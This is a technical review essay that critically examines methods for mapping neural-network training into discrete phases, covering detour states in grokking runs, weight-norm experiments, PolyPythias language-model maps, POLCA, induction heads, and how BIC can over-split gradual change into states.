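In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (September 2026), Jithendrakumar looks for discrete changes during training by counting how often a network reorganises its internal representation of the classes, and finds that networks with fewer reorganisations tend to be more accurate.

The count uses class separability, the share of the variation in a layer's activity that comes from differences between classes:

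S = B / (B + W)

B is the variation between classes, and W is the variation within them. The rule records a transition whenever S in any of four monitored layers has changed since the last measurement by more than 5% of its value at epoch zero.

Jithendrakumar fine-tuned three ResNets, pretrained on ImageNet, for 50 epochs each. The 75 runs used ten seeds per network on CIFAR-10 and five per network on each of the other benchmarks. CIFAR-10-C uses corrupted images to test networks trained on CIFAR-10. The middle columns give the average number of transitions and the test accuracy.

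| Benchmark | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Correlation | Correlation within architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7; 85.5% | 7.7; 79.6% | 8.7; 74.0% | −0.84 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8; 56.6% | 7.8; 49.1% | 7.8; 46.2% | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | 6.6; 47.3% | 8.2; 47.3% | 8.6; 43.9% | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.4; 64.9% | 7.2; 65.7% | 8.0; 63.1% | −0.19 | −0.24 |

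The strong correlations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come almost entirely from differences between the three networks. The deeper networks had many more transitions and lower accuracy than ResNet-18. Among runs of the same network, none of the correlations is statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, the number of layers predicts accuracy better than the transition count does, with a correlation of −0.93. Deeper ResNets usually do better, so the training recipe may just have suited ResNet-18.

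Jithendrakumar puts more weight on another check, which treats depth as a number and leaves a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100. But the average count there jumps from 0.8 at 18 layers to 7.8 at 50 and is still 7.8 at 101. A straight line can't fit that pattern, so the correlation still partly reflects differences between architectures.

Jithendrakumar measured separability only every five epochs, which also limits the count to nine or ten transitions, and the deeper networks were already close to that limit. Jithendrakumar tested no threshold other than 5% and did not try reducing the number of transitions to see whether accuracy improved.

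The rule can also count gradual changes as transitions. If separability rose smoothly by 1.2% of its starting value per epoch, it would rise by 6% over the five epochs between measurements, and the rule would count a transition at every measurement. It would count none in the same run if separability were measured every epoch.

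## Do detour states slow learning or only mark slow runs?

Hu and colleagues relate the time a run spends in each state to its outcome. They conclude that certain optional states, which they call detour states, slow convergence. Another possible explanation is that slow runs spend longer in these states because they are slow.

### The definition and the regression behind it

A latent state is a detour state if it meets two conditions:

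- Some runs converge without visiting it.
- Its coefficient is positive in a linear regression that predicts convergence time.

The regression ignores the order of the states. It describes each run by its bag of states, the fraction of checkpoints in each state:

P(k) = (number of checkpoints in state k) / T

T is the number of checkpoints in the whole run. The regression then looks for the coefficients β that best fit this equation over the 40 runs:

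convergence time ≈ b + β₁P(1) + β₂P(2) + … + β_K P(K)

The constant b is the intercept, which some regressions omit. To measure convergence time, Hu and colleagues set the accuracy threshold slightly below the best the networks achieve, such as 90% for modular addition and sparse parity or 97% for MNIST.

They also report a trajectory dissimilarity, the average Wasserstein distance between two runs' bags of states. This distance is the least work needed to turn one bag into the other, where work is the fraction moved times how far it moves. Suppose one run spends 20% of its checkpoints in state 1 and 80% in state 3, and another spends half in each. Then 30% of the checkpoints have to move between states. If all states are one unit apart, the distance is 0.3. If the gap between two states is the difference between their numbers, the distance is 0.6, and renumbering the states would change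 it. The published formula doesn't define the gap, so small differences in dissimilarity between maps may mean little.

| Training runs | R² | p-value | Dissimilarity | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.977 | < 0.001 | 0.496 | Yes |
| Sparse parity | 0.961 | < 0.001 | 0.183 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 0.905 | < 0.001 | 0.806 | Yes |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 0.514 | < 0.001 | 0.038 | No |
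| CIFAR-100 | 0.094 | 0.469 | 0.028 | No |
| MNIST | 0.049 | 0.611 | 0.063 | No |

R², the share of the variance in convergence time that the regression explains, is highest for the three maps with forks. The detour states are states 2 and 5 for modular addition, state 0 for sparse parity and state 1 for destabilised CIFAR-100. A linear map can't have detour states, because every run visits every state.

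Hu and colleagues warn that they are "not forecasting when a model will converge from earlier timesteps". Elsewhere they make causal claims, such as that generalisation "can be sped up by avoiding detour states", but a good fit is not enough to support such claims.

Nor is a detour always a departure from the usual route. This is how the 40 modular addition runs left state 1:

| First edge | Runs | Mean convergence epoch |
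|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 2 | 1,810 ± 72 |
| 1 → 2 | 34 | 2,950 ± 104 |
| 1 → 5 | 4 | 5,450 ± 313 |

State 2 counts as a detour although at least 34 runs pass through it. Sparse parity is a more extreme case, since 39 runs went from state 2 to state 0 and only one went straight to state 5, according to the poster Hu and colleagues presented at the 2023 workshop. Calling state 0 "optional" therefore depends on a single run.

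### The predictors already contain the answer

The fractions come from the whole run, including the checkpoints after convergence. This creates a problem that follows from Hu and colleagues' definitions, although they don't discuss it.

Suppose a map has two states, and every run has 100 checkpoints and changes state exactly when it converges. Runs that converge at checkpoints 30 and 70 then spend 30% and 70% of their time in the first state. This fraction is the convergence time divided by the length of the run, so the regression fits perfectly, but it doesn't show why one run was slower than the other.

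Adding an optional state doesn't remove the problem. In the following invented example, runs start in state A, may pass through state B, and converge on entering state C:

| Run | Checkpoints in A | In B | In C | Converges at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Second | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Third | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

B meets both conditions for a detour state, even though the two runs that visit it converge sooner, which makes it look like a shortcut. B is optional, and its regression coefficient is positive. Convergence time is always the time in A plus the time in B, so when it is measured as a fraction of the run and the regression has no intercept, A and B get coefficients of 1 and C gets a coefficient of 0.

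The published coefficients for modular addition come close to this pattern. They are 0.98, 1.19 and 0.95 for states 1, 2 and 5, which runs pass through before they reach a low loss in state 3, and −0.15, −0.20 and 0.18 for states 0, 3 and 4. States 0 and 4 are on none of the three routes from state 1 to state 3, so runs probably reach them later. The regression seems mostly to add up the time before convergence. The match to 1 and 0 depends on how Hu and colleagues scaled convergence time, which they don't state, but no rescaling would remove the split into two groups.

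A high R² is still not automatic, as the image classifiers show. It requires the states to change at about the time the accuracy passes the threshold. If a CIFAR-100 run passes 60% accuracy in the middle of a state, the fractions don't directly record when it did so. The R² of 0.977 for modular addition therefore means that some of the state boundaries fall close to convergence. This makes the states good markers, but it doesn't show that they cause delays.

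The first edge out of state 1 is better evidence because it doesn't include the time spent in each state. If the ± figures in the table of first edges are standard deviations, which edge a run takes accounts alone for about 97% of the variance in convergence time, nearly as much as the full regression. The four runs that go to state 5 account for about four fifths of the variance between the three first-edge groups.

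Even this may not be an early sign. The two fastest runs leave state 1 by entering state 3, where the loss becomes low, so for them this transition may come no earlier than convergence. The rescaling within each run also uses later checkpoints. A forecast would need a scale fixed in advance, states from only the first part of each run, and a test on new seeds.

### A positive coefficient can be a matter of convention

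The second condition has a problem of its own. The fractions for any run add up to 1, so for any number c:

b + Σ βₖP(k) = (b − c) + Σ (βₖ + c)P(k)

Adding a constant to every coefficient and subtracting it from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, lowering all the modular addition coefficients by 1 and raising the intercept by 1 changes the coefficient of state 5 from 0.95 to −0.05, so state 5 would no longer be a detour state even though it is on the slowest route. Raising all the coefficients by 0.21 would make them all positive.

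Without an intercept, the coefficients are uniquely determined, but positive signs mean little. Each coefficient is the predicted convergence time of an imaginary run that spends all its time in that state. Convergence times are positive, so most of the coefficients will be too. For destabilised CIFAR-100, all five are positive, including the 0.28 for state 2, which the fast runs enter first. The second condition, that the coefficient be positive, therefore rules out no states there, so any state that some run skips counts as a detour.

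Hu and colleagues don't say whether they fitted an intercept, and their software may not have added one automatically. Users of the statsmodels library, for example, have to add a column of ones by hand, as the programming tutorial *Linear Regression with statsmodels* shows. The values near one and zero for modular addition suggest a fit without an intercept, but don't prove it.

Differences between coefficients avoid the problem, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the differences unchanged. The natural comparisons are with the state where runs start and the state that fast runs enter next:

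| Training runs | Detour state | Starting state | Next state on the fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | State 2: 1.19; state 5: 0.95 | State 1: 0.98 | State 3: −0.20 |
| Sparse parity | State 0: 0.77 | State 2: 0.98 | State 5: 1.13 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | State 1: 1.20 | State 3: 1.91 | State 2: 0.28 |

For modular addition, time in state 5 predicts about the same delay as time in state 1, which every run visits. For sparse parity, the detour state has a lower coefficient than either of the others, so moving time from state 5 to the supposed detour would predict earlier convergence. Destabilised CIFAR-100 fits the idea of a detour best, because time in state 1 predicts much later convergence than time in state 2. But the starting state has the highest coefficient.

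Hu and colleagues suggest using the same regression for other outcomes, such as a trained model's gender bias. That would avoid the circularity because gender bias isn't a length of time, so the fractions wouldn't partly record the outcome they are used to predict. The coefficients' signs would still depend on the intercept.

### Holding the weight norm in place

Intervening in training is the most direct way to separate cause from correlation. Hu and colleagues intervened when they stabilised training on modular addition, but that changed the whole training process, so the detour states may have disappeared as a side effect. A narrower test would change one property of a state and keep the training recipe the same. The L2 norm is the obvious choice, because Hu and colleagues link the fastest route to a "just-right" fall in the norm.

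Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already controlled the norm. To study how the loss depends on it, they rescaled the weights to their original norm after every update, so the optimiser could change only their direction. Networks below a certain norm could not fit the training data well, while above it many solutions fitted the training data without generalising. Generalisation was best in a shell around that norm, the "Goldilocks zone". On this account, grokking takes a long time because the weights start outside the shell and weight decay shrinks them slowly. Starting with larger weights induced grokking on tasks where it doesn't normally occur.

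Hu and colleagues say their "just-right" fall aligns with this idea, but the fall is a change in standardised units, while the Goldilocks zone is a range of actual norms. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that the norm's rate of change is crucial as well as its current value. The journal version omits this suggestion from the comparison.

The most thorough test so far is by Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59 and found that untouched runs generalised when the norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the runs with the same initial weights and training data. From a point after memorisation, they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The medians below are for 16 seeds:

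| Held norm | Relative to 54.6 | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so none of these values is a gate that a run must pass through. What changed was the waiting time, which grew roughly exponentially:

waiting time ∝ exp(7.5 × relative norm)

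Raising the relative norm by 0.1 about doubled the wait, although the wait grew more slowly at the top of the range. An eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the wait by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm. Runs held at their natural norm took about as long as untouched runs, so the rescaling itself did not cause the longer waits.

When Truong and colleagues rescaled the norm once and let training continue, the median stayed within about 15% of that of the untouched runs, because the optimiser soon brought the norm back. Spending a short time in a state with an unusual norm might therefore do little harm, but a long time there could matter a great deal.

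This is strong evidence that a high norm can delay generalisation, but it applies to some networks more than others. The effect was steeper in a one-layer attention model without layer normalisation, with medians of 718, 6,608 and 73,966 steps at relative norms of 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15. That model resembles the transformer used for the forked modular addition map. With layer normalisation, holding one group of weights at a higher norm at most about doubled the time to generalise. For sparse parity, holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker weight decay, so the experiment gives less support to the idea that the norm has a separate effect.

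### Is there a "just-right" fall?

The experiments give stronger evidence that the norm's level affects learning speed than that there is a best size for its fall. In the modulo 59 experiment, networks with the lowest norm learned fastest, rather than those with an intermediate norm. But a norm can be too low. With a modulus of 31, networks held at 0.85 of their natural norm memorised the training data but didn't generalise in the time allowed.

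This makes the slowest route on the modular addition map puzzling. Runs that go to state 5 have the largest drop in norm on leaving state 1, and a lower norm should usually help. Their norm may have dropped below the level at which the solution can form, or the large drop may be an artifact of rescaling each run separately. Plotting the raw norms of the four runs would be a simple first check.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) gives some evidence that speed matters. It tracked the norm in 20 training configurations, 14 of which had a clear gap between memorisation and generalisation. Configurations in which the norm fell faster grokked sooner, with no sign that a fall could be too large. The norm at memorisation had almost no relation to the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.06). However, the configurations differed in more than their seeds, so a setting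 such as weight decay could have controlled both how fast the norm fell and when the network grokked.

The norm doesn't have to fall for a network to generalise. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) trained networks on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, and they grokked while their norms kept rising. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar results for modular addition and for MNIST with a modified loss function. These results are consistent with the experiment that held norms fixed, in which networks also generalised, and they undermine the idea that a run has to lose a particular amount of norm.

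Runs with similar norms can also learn very differently. In *Deep Grokking* (2024), two networks of the same depth trained on different amounts of data had almost the same norm curves but generalised differently. The entropy experiment on modular addition delayed generalisation without changing the norm's usual course. A detour state defined largely by its norm could therefore contain both fast and slow runs.

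### Forcing a run into a detour state

None of these experiments moved a run into or out of a fitted latent state. The matched design of Truong and colleagues could be adapted to do so. The first step would be to refit the modular addition map with a common scale, so that it could label checkpoints during training. Researchers would then copy a run in state 1, after memorisation, along with its optimiser's running averages and the order of its future batches. Each copy would get a different treatment:

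| Treatment | If state 5 slows learning | If state 5 only marks slow runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the run alone | Baseline | Baseline |
| Rescale at every step, but to the baseline run's norm | No change | No change |
| Hold a fast run in state 5 for 500 or 1,000 epochs | Later convergence, especially after the longer stay | Little change |
| Keep a run that would enter state 5 out of it | Earlier convergence | Still slow |

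The outcome should be the time when validation accuracy passes 90%, measured without using the states. This would avoid the circularity in the regression.

It would be hard to put a network into state 5 without damaging it in some other way. The state is a region in the space of 14 statistics, and multiplying all the weights by one number changes the norms but not the L1/L2 ratio, so researchers would have to adjust several statistics together and check that the model assigned the run to state 5. They should also reach the state in at least two ways, perhaps by rescaling whole layers in one set of copies and adding a penalty to the loss in another. If the two methods put runs in the same state but caused different delays, the state label alone would not explain the delay.

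The experiment would also need many more seeds. Only four of the original 40 runs went to state 5, and only two went directly to state 3. At the same rates, 400 seeds would give about 40 runs that go to state 5 and 20 that go directly to state 3.

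## Do language models follow the same kind of map?

Language models learn to predict hidden or upcoming words, usually in a single pass through a very large body of text. Because they see little of the text more than once, they have less to memorise, so there is less reason to expect grokking or the forks that came with it on small tasks. Most of the language models' maps are linear, as expected, but the earliest one forks.

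### Five runs of BERT

Hu and colleagues used the MultiBERTs, a public set of models that repeat the training of Google's language model BERT with different random seeds. Their map covers five runs and forks at state 2, where two runs go to state 0 and three go to state 3. The average weight rises and then falls on one path and falls and then rises on the other, but all five runs end at about the same value. The figure caption and the main text disagree about which path is which. The training loss falls at much the same rate in every run, so the fork can't be seen in the loss.

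Hu and colleagues suggest that the fork could matter in other ways, because the finished MultiBERTs differ in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks. They did not compare the two paths on either measure, and five runs could hardly settle the question. The two runs on one path would have the two highest bias scores by chance one time in ten.

The rescaling within each run may also contribute to the fork, because it gives the tiny average weight the same standard deviation as every other statistic. A drift too small to affect the network's predictions could therefore split the map. The data is also limited, with only 28 intermediate checkpoints per run, or 140 in all (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). The state numbers go up to at least 4, so there are at least five states. For each state, the model has to estimate 119 means, variances and covariances from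 an average of at most 28 checkpoints.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

The PolyPythias are a much larger collection. They extend Pythia, a family of language models released for research on training, with one run at each size. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine more runs, each with a different random seed, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. Each run trains for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and has 154 saved checkpoints.

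The researchers computed 14 statistics for every checkpoint and fitted a separate hidden Markov model for each language model size. They gave each hidden Markov model five states so that the sizes would be comparable. Five was close to the best number by the BIC in each case.

In 48 of the 50 runs, the network goes through the five states in order. The exceptions are seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, the only runs whose training loss spiked and whose final accuracy stood out from that of the other seeds. They go directly from state 2 to state 4 and then fall back to state 0. The table gives the changes in the three most influential statistics on these edges, in standard deviations.

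| Edge | Used by | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 | Stable runs only | Median bias −0.44, L2 norm −0.42, variance of the weights −0.50 |
| 2 → 4 | Unstable runs only | Spectral norm +1.41, variance of the biases +1.79, variance of the singular values +1.71 |
| 4 → 0 | Unstable runs only | L1/L2 +2.76, variance of the biases −2.43, variance of the singular values −2.99 |

The changes on the unstable edges are several times as large as those on the ordinary edge. This fork also differs from the one in modular addition, where the slow runs still learned to add. The two runs here left the common path and ended with worse scores.

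Both runs entered state 2 too early and skipped state 3 long before their benchmark scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues call this an early signal of instability, which fairly describes the finished runs. But the state labels again come from complete runs, so someone watching seed 4 during training would not have had them.

### What ten runs can show about performance

Van der Wal and colleagues then used each run's bag of states to predict its final score, which is its average accuracy on four benchmarks relative to the other seeds of the same size. They report R² for each size but not the R² expected by chance. With ten runs, each unrelated predictor raises R² by one ninth on average, so a five-state bag, which has four free counts, has an expected R² of about 0.44 by chance.

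| Size | R² | Chance of an R² this high if states and scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.75 | 9% |
| 31M | 0.64 | 20% |
| 70M | 0.41 | 54% |
| 160M | 0.03 | Over 95% |
| 410M | 0.99 | Below 0.1% |

If scores are normally distributed, as the last column assumes, none of the four smaller sizes shows a clear relation between states and performance, even though 0.75 and 0.64 seem high. At 160 million parameters, every run leaves state 0 at the same step, so only three counts can vary and the expected value drops to 0.33, still well above the reported 0.03.

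The R² of 0.99 at 410 million parameters is far above chance, but it depends almost entirely on the two unstable runs, seeds 3 and 4, which also break the assumption of normal scores. The values the paper lists as regression coefficients for this size are probably the fitted scores, because there is one per seed and they add up to zero. The score is −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. Seed 4 contributes about 82% of the variation in these scores. A regression using only indicators for seeds 3 and 4 would reach an R² of about 0.98.

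The map uses only crude statistics of the weights, but it does identify the runs that went wrong. It adds very little information about which of the eight stable runs did better. The analysis also has the weaknesses of any regression on a bag of states.

### Borrowing a map from a smaller model

Training a 410M model ten times takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a map made from runs of smaller models also worked for the 410M model. Van der Wal and colleagues used the hidden Markov model fitted to each smaller size to label the checkpoints of the 410M runs, then repeated the regression.

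| Size used to fit the states | R² for 410M scores | Fitted score for seed 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.18 | −0.21 |
| 31M | 0.97 | −2.78 |
| 70M | 0.97 | −2.75 |
| 160M | 0.96 | −2.74 |
| 410M | 0.99 | −2.80 |

Three of the four borrowed models separate seed 4 from the rest, even though none of the smaller runs was unstable. This is encouraging for the practical use of training maps, because states learned from ordinary runs could help detect an abnormal one. The 14M model does not separate seed 4, so the smallest size is not always enough.

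Only the labelling transfers here, because the regression was fitted to and evaluated on the final scores of the same ten 410M runs. A stricter test would predict each run's score using a regression fitted to the other nine. But with seed 4 left out, the only failure in the fitting data would be seed 3's, which was much milder.

The researchers also tried using only the first part of each run, since the point of a forecast would be to stop a bad run early. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction, and stopping then would save no more than 16% of the training. Step 120,000 is also later than the average step at which the stable 410M runs enter their last state, so little of the path was left to predict.

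### When the transitions happen

The table below gives the average step, in thousands, at which runs move to the next state, with the spread between seeds. The 410M row leaves out the two unstable runs.

| Size | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
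| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

These figures do not match the text of *PolyPythias*, which puts the first transition around step 1,000, the next two between 1,000 and 10,000, and the last around 100,000. In the table, the second transition comes at step 18,000 or later on average at every model size, and the third at 58,000 or later. The table is safer to rely on because it gives averages for each size.

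The later transitions come at regular intervals. At 14 million parameters, the gaps between them are 33,000, 34,000 and 36,000 steps, and another 35,000 steps remain after the last one. The spacing is less even at the other sizes, but the last two transitions are still 35,000 to 41,000 steps apart. We would also expect regular gaps if the model were cutting a gradual change into equal pieces.

Timing varies little between seeds except at 410 million parameters. At that size, the spread in the timing of the first transition is larger than the average, so some of the eight "stable" runs must have left state 0 much later than others, though all eight took the same route.

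Van der Wal and colleagues write that they standardised the statistics across seeds for each checkpoint. Taken literally, this would subtract the average course of training and leave only the differences between seeds. It is hard to see how a model could then find transitions that nearly all the seeds make at the same time, so the actual scaling was probably different.

### Reordering the text

A seed shuffles the training data but keeps the same mixture throughout. Elgaar and Amiri made a more drastic change. They cut the Pile, the collection of texts behind Pythia, into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained models on exactly the same samples in four orders. One order was random. The others sorted the samples by the age at which people usually learn their words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs:

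verb variation = number of different verbs / √(total number of verbs)

A sample with 100 verbs, 50 of them different, scores 5. In each case the order ran from low scores to high, and samples with higher scores tended to have higher loss.

In the joint hidden Markov model fitted to runs of 14M models, training passed through the same sequence of five states for every data order, but the time spent in each state differed. Models trained on text sorted by word frequency spent longer in the phase labelled P2, and models trained on the other two sorted orders spent longer in P3. The method did not force the orders to share a sequence, so the shared sequence is good evidence that the path does not depend on a particular arrangement of the data. But the researchers fitted the map only at the smallest size, where the effects of ordering on training stability were also among the strongest.

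The change in timing is harder to interpret, because sorting by these scores also sorts the text by subject. Sorting by low word frequency puts a lot of computer code from GitHub and questions from StackExchange early in training, medical abstracts from PubMed mostly near the middle, and general web pages late. A longer stay in P2 could therefore reflect word difficulty, subject matter or both. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge this and suggest sorting within each source, which would keep the mixture of subjects steady.

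Their grammar tests show how little a shared path can say about what a model has learned. The tests, from a collection called BLiMP, ask which of two nearly identical sentences a model finds more probable, so guessing gets 50%. These are the final scores of the 14M models on two kinds of sentence:

| Order of the training text | Superlative quantifiers | Questions with a missing object |
|---|---|---|
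| Random | 61.9% | 42.4% |
| Word frequency | 35.5% | 42.9% |
| Age of acquisition | 26.3% | 53.1% |
| Verb variation | 31.4% | 54.6% |

In all four orders, the models pass through the same states and reach the same final state. Yet their accuracy on superlative quantifiers (phrases such as "at least" and "at most") differs by as much as 36 percentage points. Either the states don't capture whatever causes these differences, or the weights differ too little to affect 14 averages.

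### Breakthroughs that the average hides

A language model's average loss may hide abrupt gains in individual abilities, as the weighted total did for the network that learned many sparse parities at once. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces POLCA, a method for finding these gains. It splits the loss both by example and by direction of movement in the space of weights.

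The change in loss on one example x between two checkpoints is approximately:

ΔL(x) ≈ Σ_b ⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

Each b is a direction in weight space. The first factor measures how steeply the loss on x rises along that direction, and the second measures how far the weights moved along it. POLCA adds a small correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.01 along a direction where the slope is −2, and 0.005 along another where it is +3. The contributions are −0.02 and +0.015, so the second cancels most of the first and the loss on the example falls by only 0.005.

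Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature, picking a new one at regular intervals during training. They add up each example's contributions along each direction over time, then group examples whose running totals follow curves of similar shape. Examples in one group should depend on the same ability.

They first tested this on adding three-digit numbers, with a transformer of about 9 million parameters. The network learns the digits of the answer at different times, so grouping examples by their ordinary loss already separates the digits, but not the cases that involve carrying a 1 from the column to the right. The table shows the highest share of carries in any group, and the share of groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss has flattened.

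| How the loss is divided | Highest share of carries | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| By example only | 51.4% | 0% |
| By example and individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

With random digits, about 47% of the tens and hundreds columns involve a carry anyway, so the first row shows hardly any separation. POLCA does clearly better, but the comparison favors it somewhat. It regroups the examples for each of up to 50 directions and reports the best group, while with the ordinary loss the examples are grouped only once. Random directions do nearly as well on this measure, so much of the gain must come from splitting the loss, whichever directions are used.

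The late breakthroughs do depend on the choice of directions. The definition of a breakthrough is loose because it uses the moment when a curve accelerates most, which every curve has, even one that only fluctuates. The 35.5% is therefore not a count of separate abilities. But fluctuations should affect random directions too, and only 3.1% of their groups have late breakthroughs, which suggests that many of the late breakthroughs are real.

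The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the next word is "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Noun phrases that look similar but don't rename anything, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way along the same direction, so progress on one kind came with a smaller setback on the other. These descriptions depend partly on judgement, because the researchers refined the automatic labels by hand.

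POLCA links a movement of the weights to particular examples, whereas the hidden Markov model behind a state graph puts the whole network in one state at a time. A five-state map has only four boundaries on a linear path, so it could not separately mark when a model learns carrying digits, prepositions and dozens of other abilities, even if it learned each one abruptly.

### Can a state boundary mark a new ability?

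The best candidate is copying by induction heads, because it appears abruptly and early in nearly every language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that it appears between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. With Pythia's batches of about 2.1 million tokens, that would be steps 1,200 to 2,400. The first state transition comes at about step 2,000 in the 160M models and between steps 5,000 and 7,000 in the three smaller sizes, so the two may be connected. Van der Wal and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

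A more precise estimate makes the match worse. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with many combinations of batch size B and context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. They found that induction heads begin to form after about this many updates:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

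For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 390 steps, which is before the average first transition at every model size. Model size did not significantly affect when the heads formed, and all the PolyPythias use the same batch and context sizes. If the first transition marked the formation of induction heads, it should therefore come at about the same step in all of them, but its average ranges from 2,000 to 18,000 steps.

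The saved checkpoints are also too far apart for this question, at 1,000-step intervals after step 1,000. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model in which the induction mechanism emerged between steps 1,400 and 1,500, which would fall between two PolyPythias checkpoints. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses a newly trained 14M Pythia model with more frequent saves, because the public checkpoints were too sparse to follow the process.

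Induction heads also don't settle into a fixed state once they have formed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters each. Heads that copied strongly early in training often stopped doing so, and others took over. Of all the heads that were induction heads either at formation or at the end, only about a third were induction heads at both points. In two of the models, many heads began to direct most of their attention to the first token 10 to 20 times as far into training. In one of these, the share of such heads jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints. Xu measured the heads' activity and attention, not their weights.

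Other abilities don't fit the PolyPythias map any better. The models start to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, when typical runs of every size are still in state 0. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read parts of speech, named entities and other linguistic features from the models' internal activity. The classifiers' scores rose quickly from about step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Three of the four state transitions come after that at every size, so nobody has yet linked any of them to a specific ability.

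Even if the first boundary coincided with the formation of induction heads, that would not be enough to link them, because many things change early in training. A better test would change when the heads form and check whether the boundary moves. Olsson and colleagues changed the timing by altering the attention calculation so that the heads could form within a single layer. Aoyama and colleagues changed the training text instead of the network. When they reduced the share of passages with naturally repeated word pairs to 30%, the heads did not form. Researchers could train one small Pythia model on such text and another on ordinary text, save checkpoints every few steps, and label both runs with the same hidden Markov model. If the first boundary appeared at the same point in both runs, it could not be a sign of induction heads.

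## Are the states real or slices of a continuous process?

Nobody has tied the later boundaries in the language-model maps to a particular ability, possibly because nothing special happens there. A hidden Markov model has to put every checkpoint in one of its states. If the weights change gradually throughout training, it will divide that change into pieces that look much like a sequence of regimes.

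### A straight line becomes eleven states

Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints and a single statistic that rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line, with almost no noise. This run has no regimes, because every step is like the one before it.

A single Gaussian state has to cover the whole range from 0 to 1, which has a variance of 1/12. Two states can cover half of the range each, and halving the range divides the variance by four. For 1,000 observations, this raises the log-likelihood by:

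(1,000 / 2) × ln 4 ≈ 693

The second state adds five parameters (a mean, a variance, two transition probabilities and an initial probability). The BIC, which charges for extra parameters, sets a penalty of about 17 for them on the same scale. The switch from one state to the other costs about 7 more, because a switch is improbable in a model whose states last for 500 checkpoints. The BIC therefore prefers two states by a margin of 669, and it doesn't stop there:

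| States | Gain in log-likelihood over one state | Switches and BIC penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 693 | 24 | 669 |
| 6 | 1,792 | 186 | 1,606 |
| 11 | 2,398 | 539 | 1,859 |
| 20 | 2,996 | 1,603 | 1,393 |

Eleven is the best number. The resulting map would be linear, with each state lasting about 91 checkpoints.

The steepness of the line doesn't matter. A rise from 0 to 0.001 gives the same result if the noise is smaller in proportion, and rescaling within each run makes the two cases identical. Moderate noise doesn't change much either. If its standard deviation were a tenth of the whole rise, the second state would still add about 554 to the log-likelihood. Calculating the BIC on held-out runs, as Hu and colleagues do, doesn't help if those runs follow the same line. Holding runs out guards against fitting noise, but here the model is using states that aren't real to fit a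 slope that is.

Statisticians who study animal movement know this problem well. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated data with exactly two true states. In each set of simulations they added one feature that the standard model ignores, then let the BIC choose between two and five states. They generated 100 data sets for each feature:

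| Feature that the fitted model ignores | Data sets in which the BIC chose too many states |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Averages differ between individuals | 21 |
| Averages drift within each state | 95 |
| The chance of leaving a state depends on the time already spent there | 100 |

Training runs probably have all of these features, with seeds in place of individual animals. A training map may therefore have too many states even where real regimes exist. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) gives the same explanation, that the AIC and the BIC select models with extra states because those states make up for structure missing from the model.

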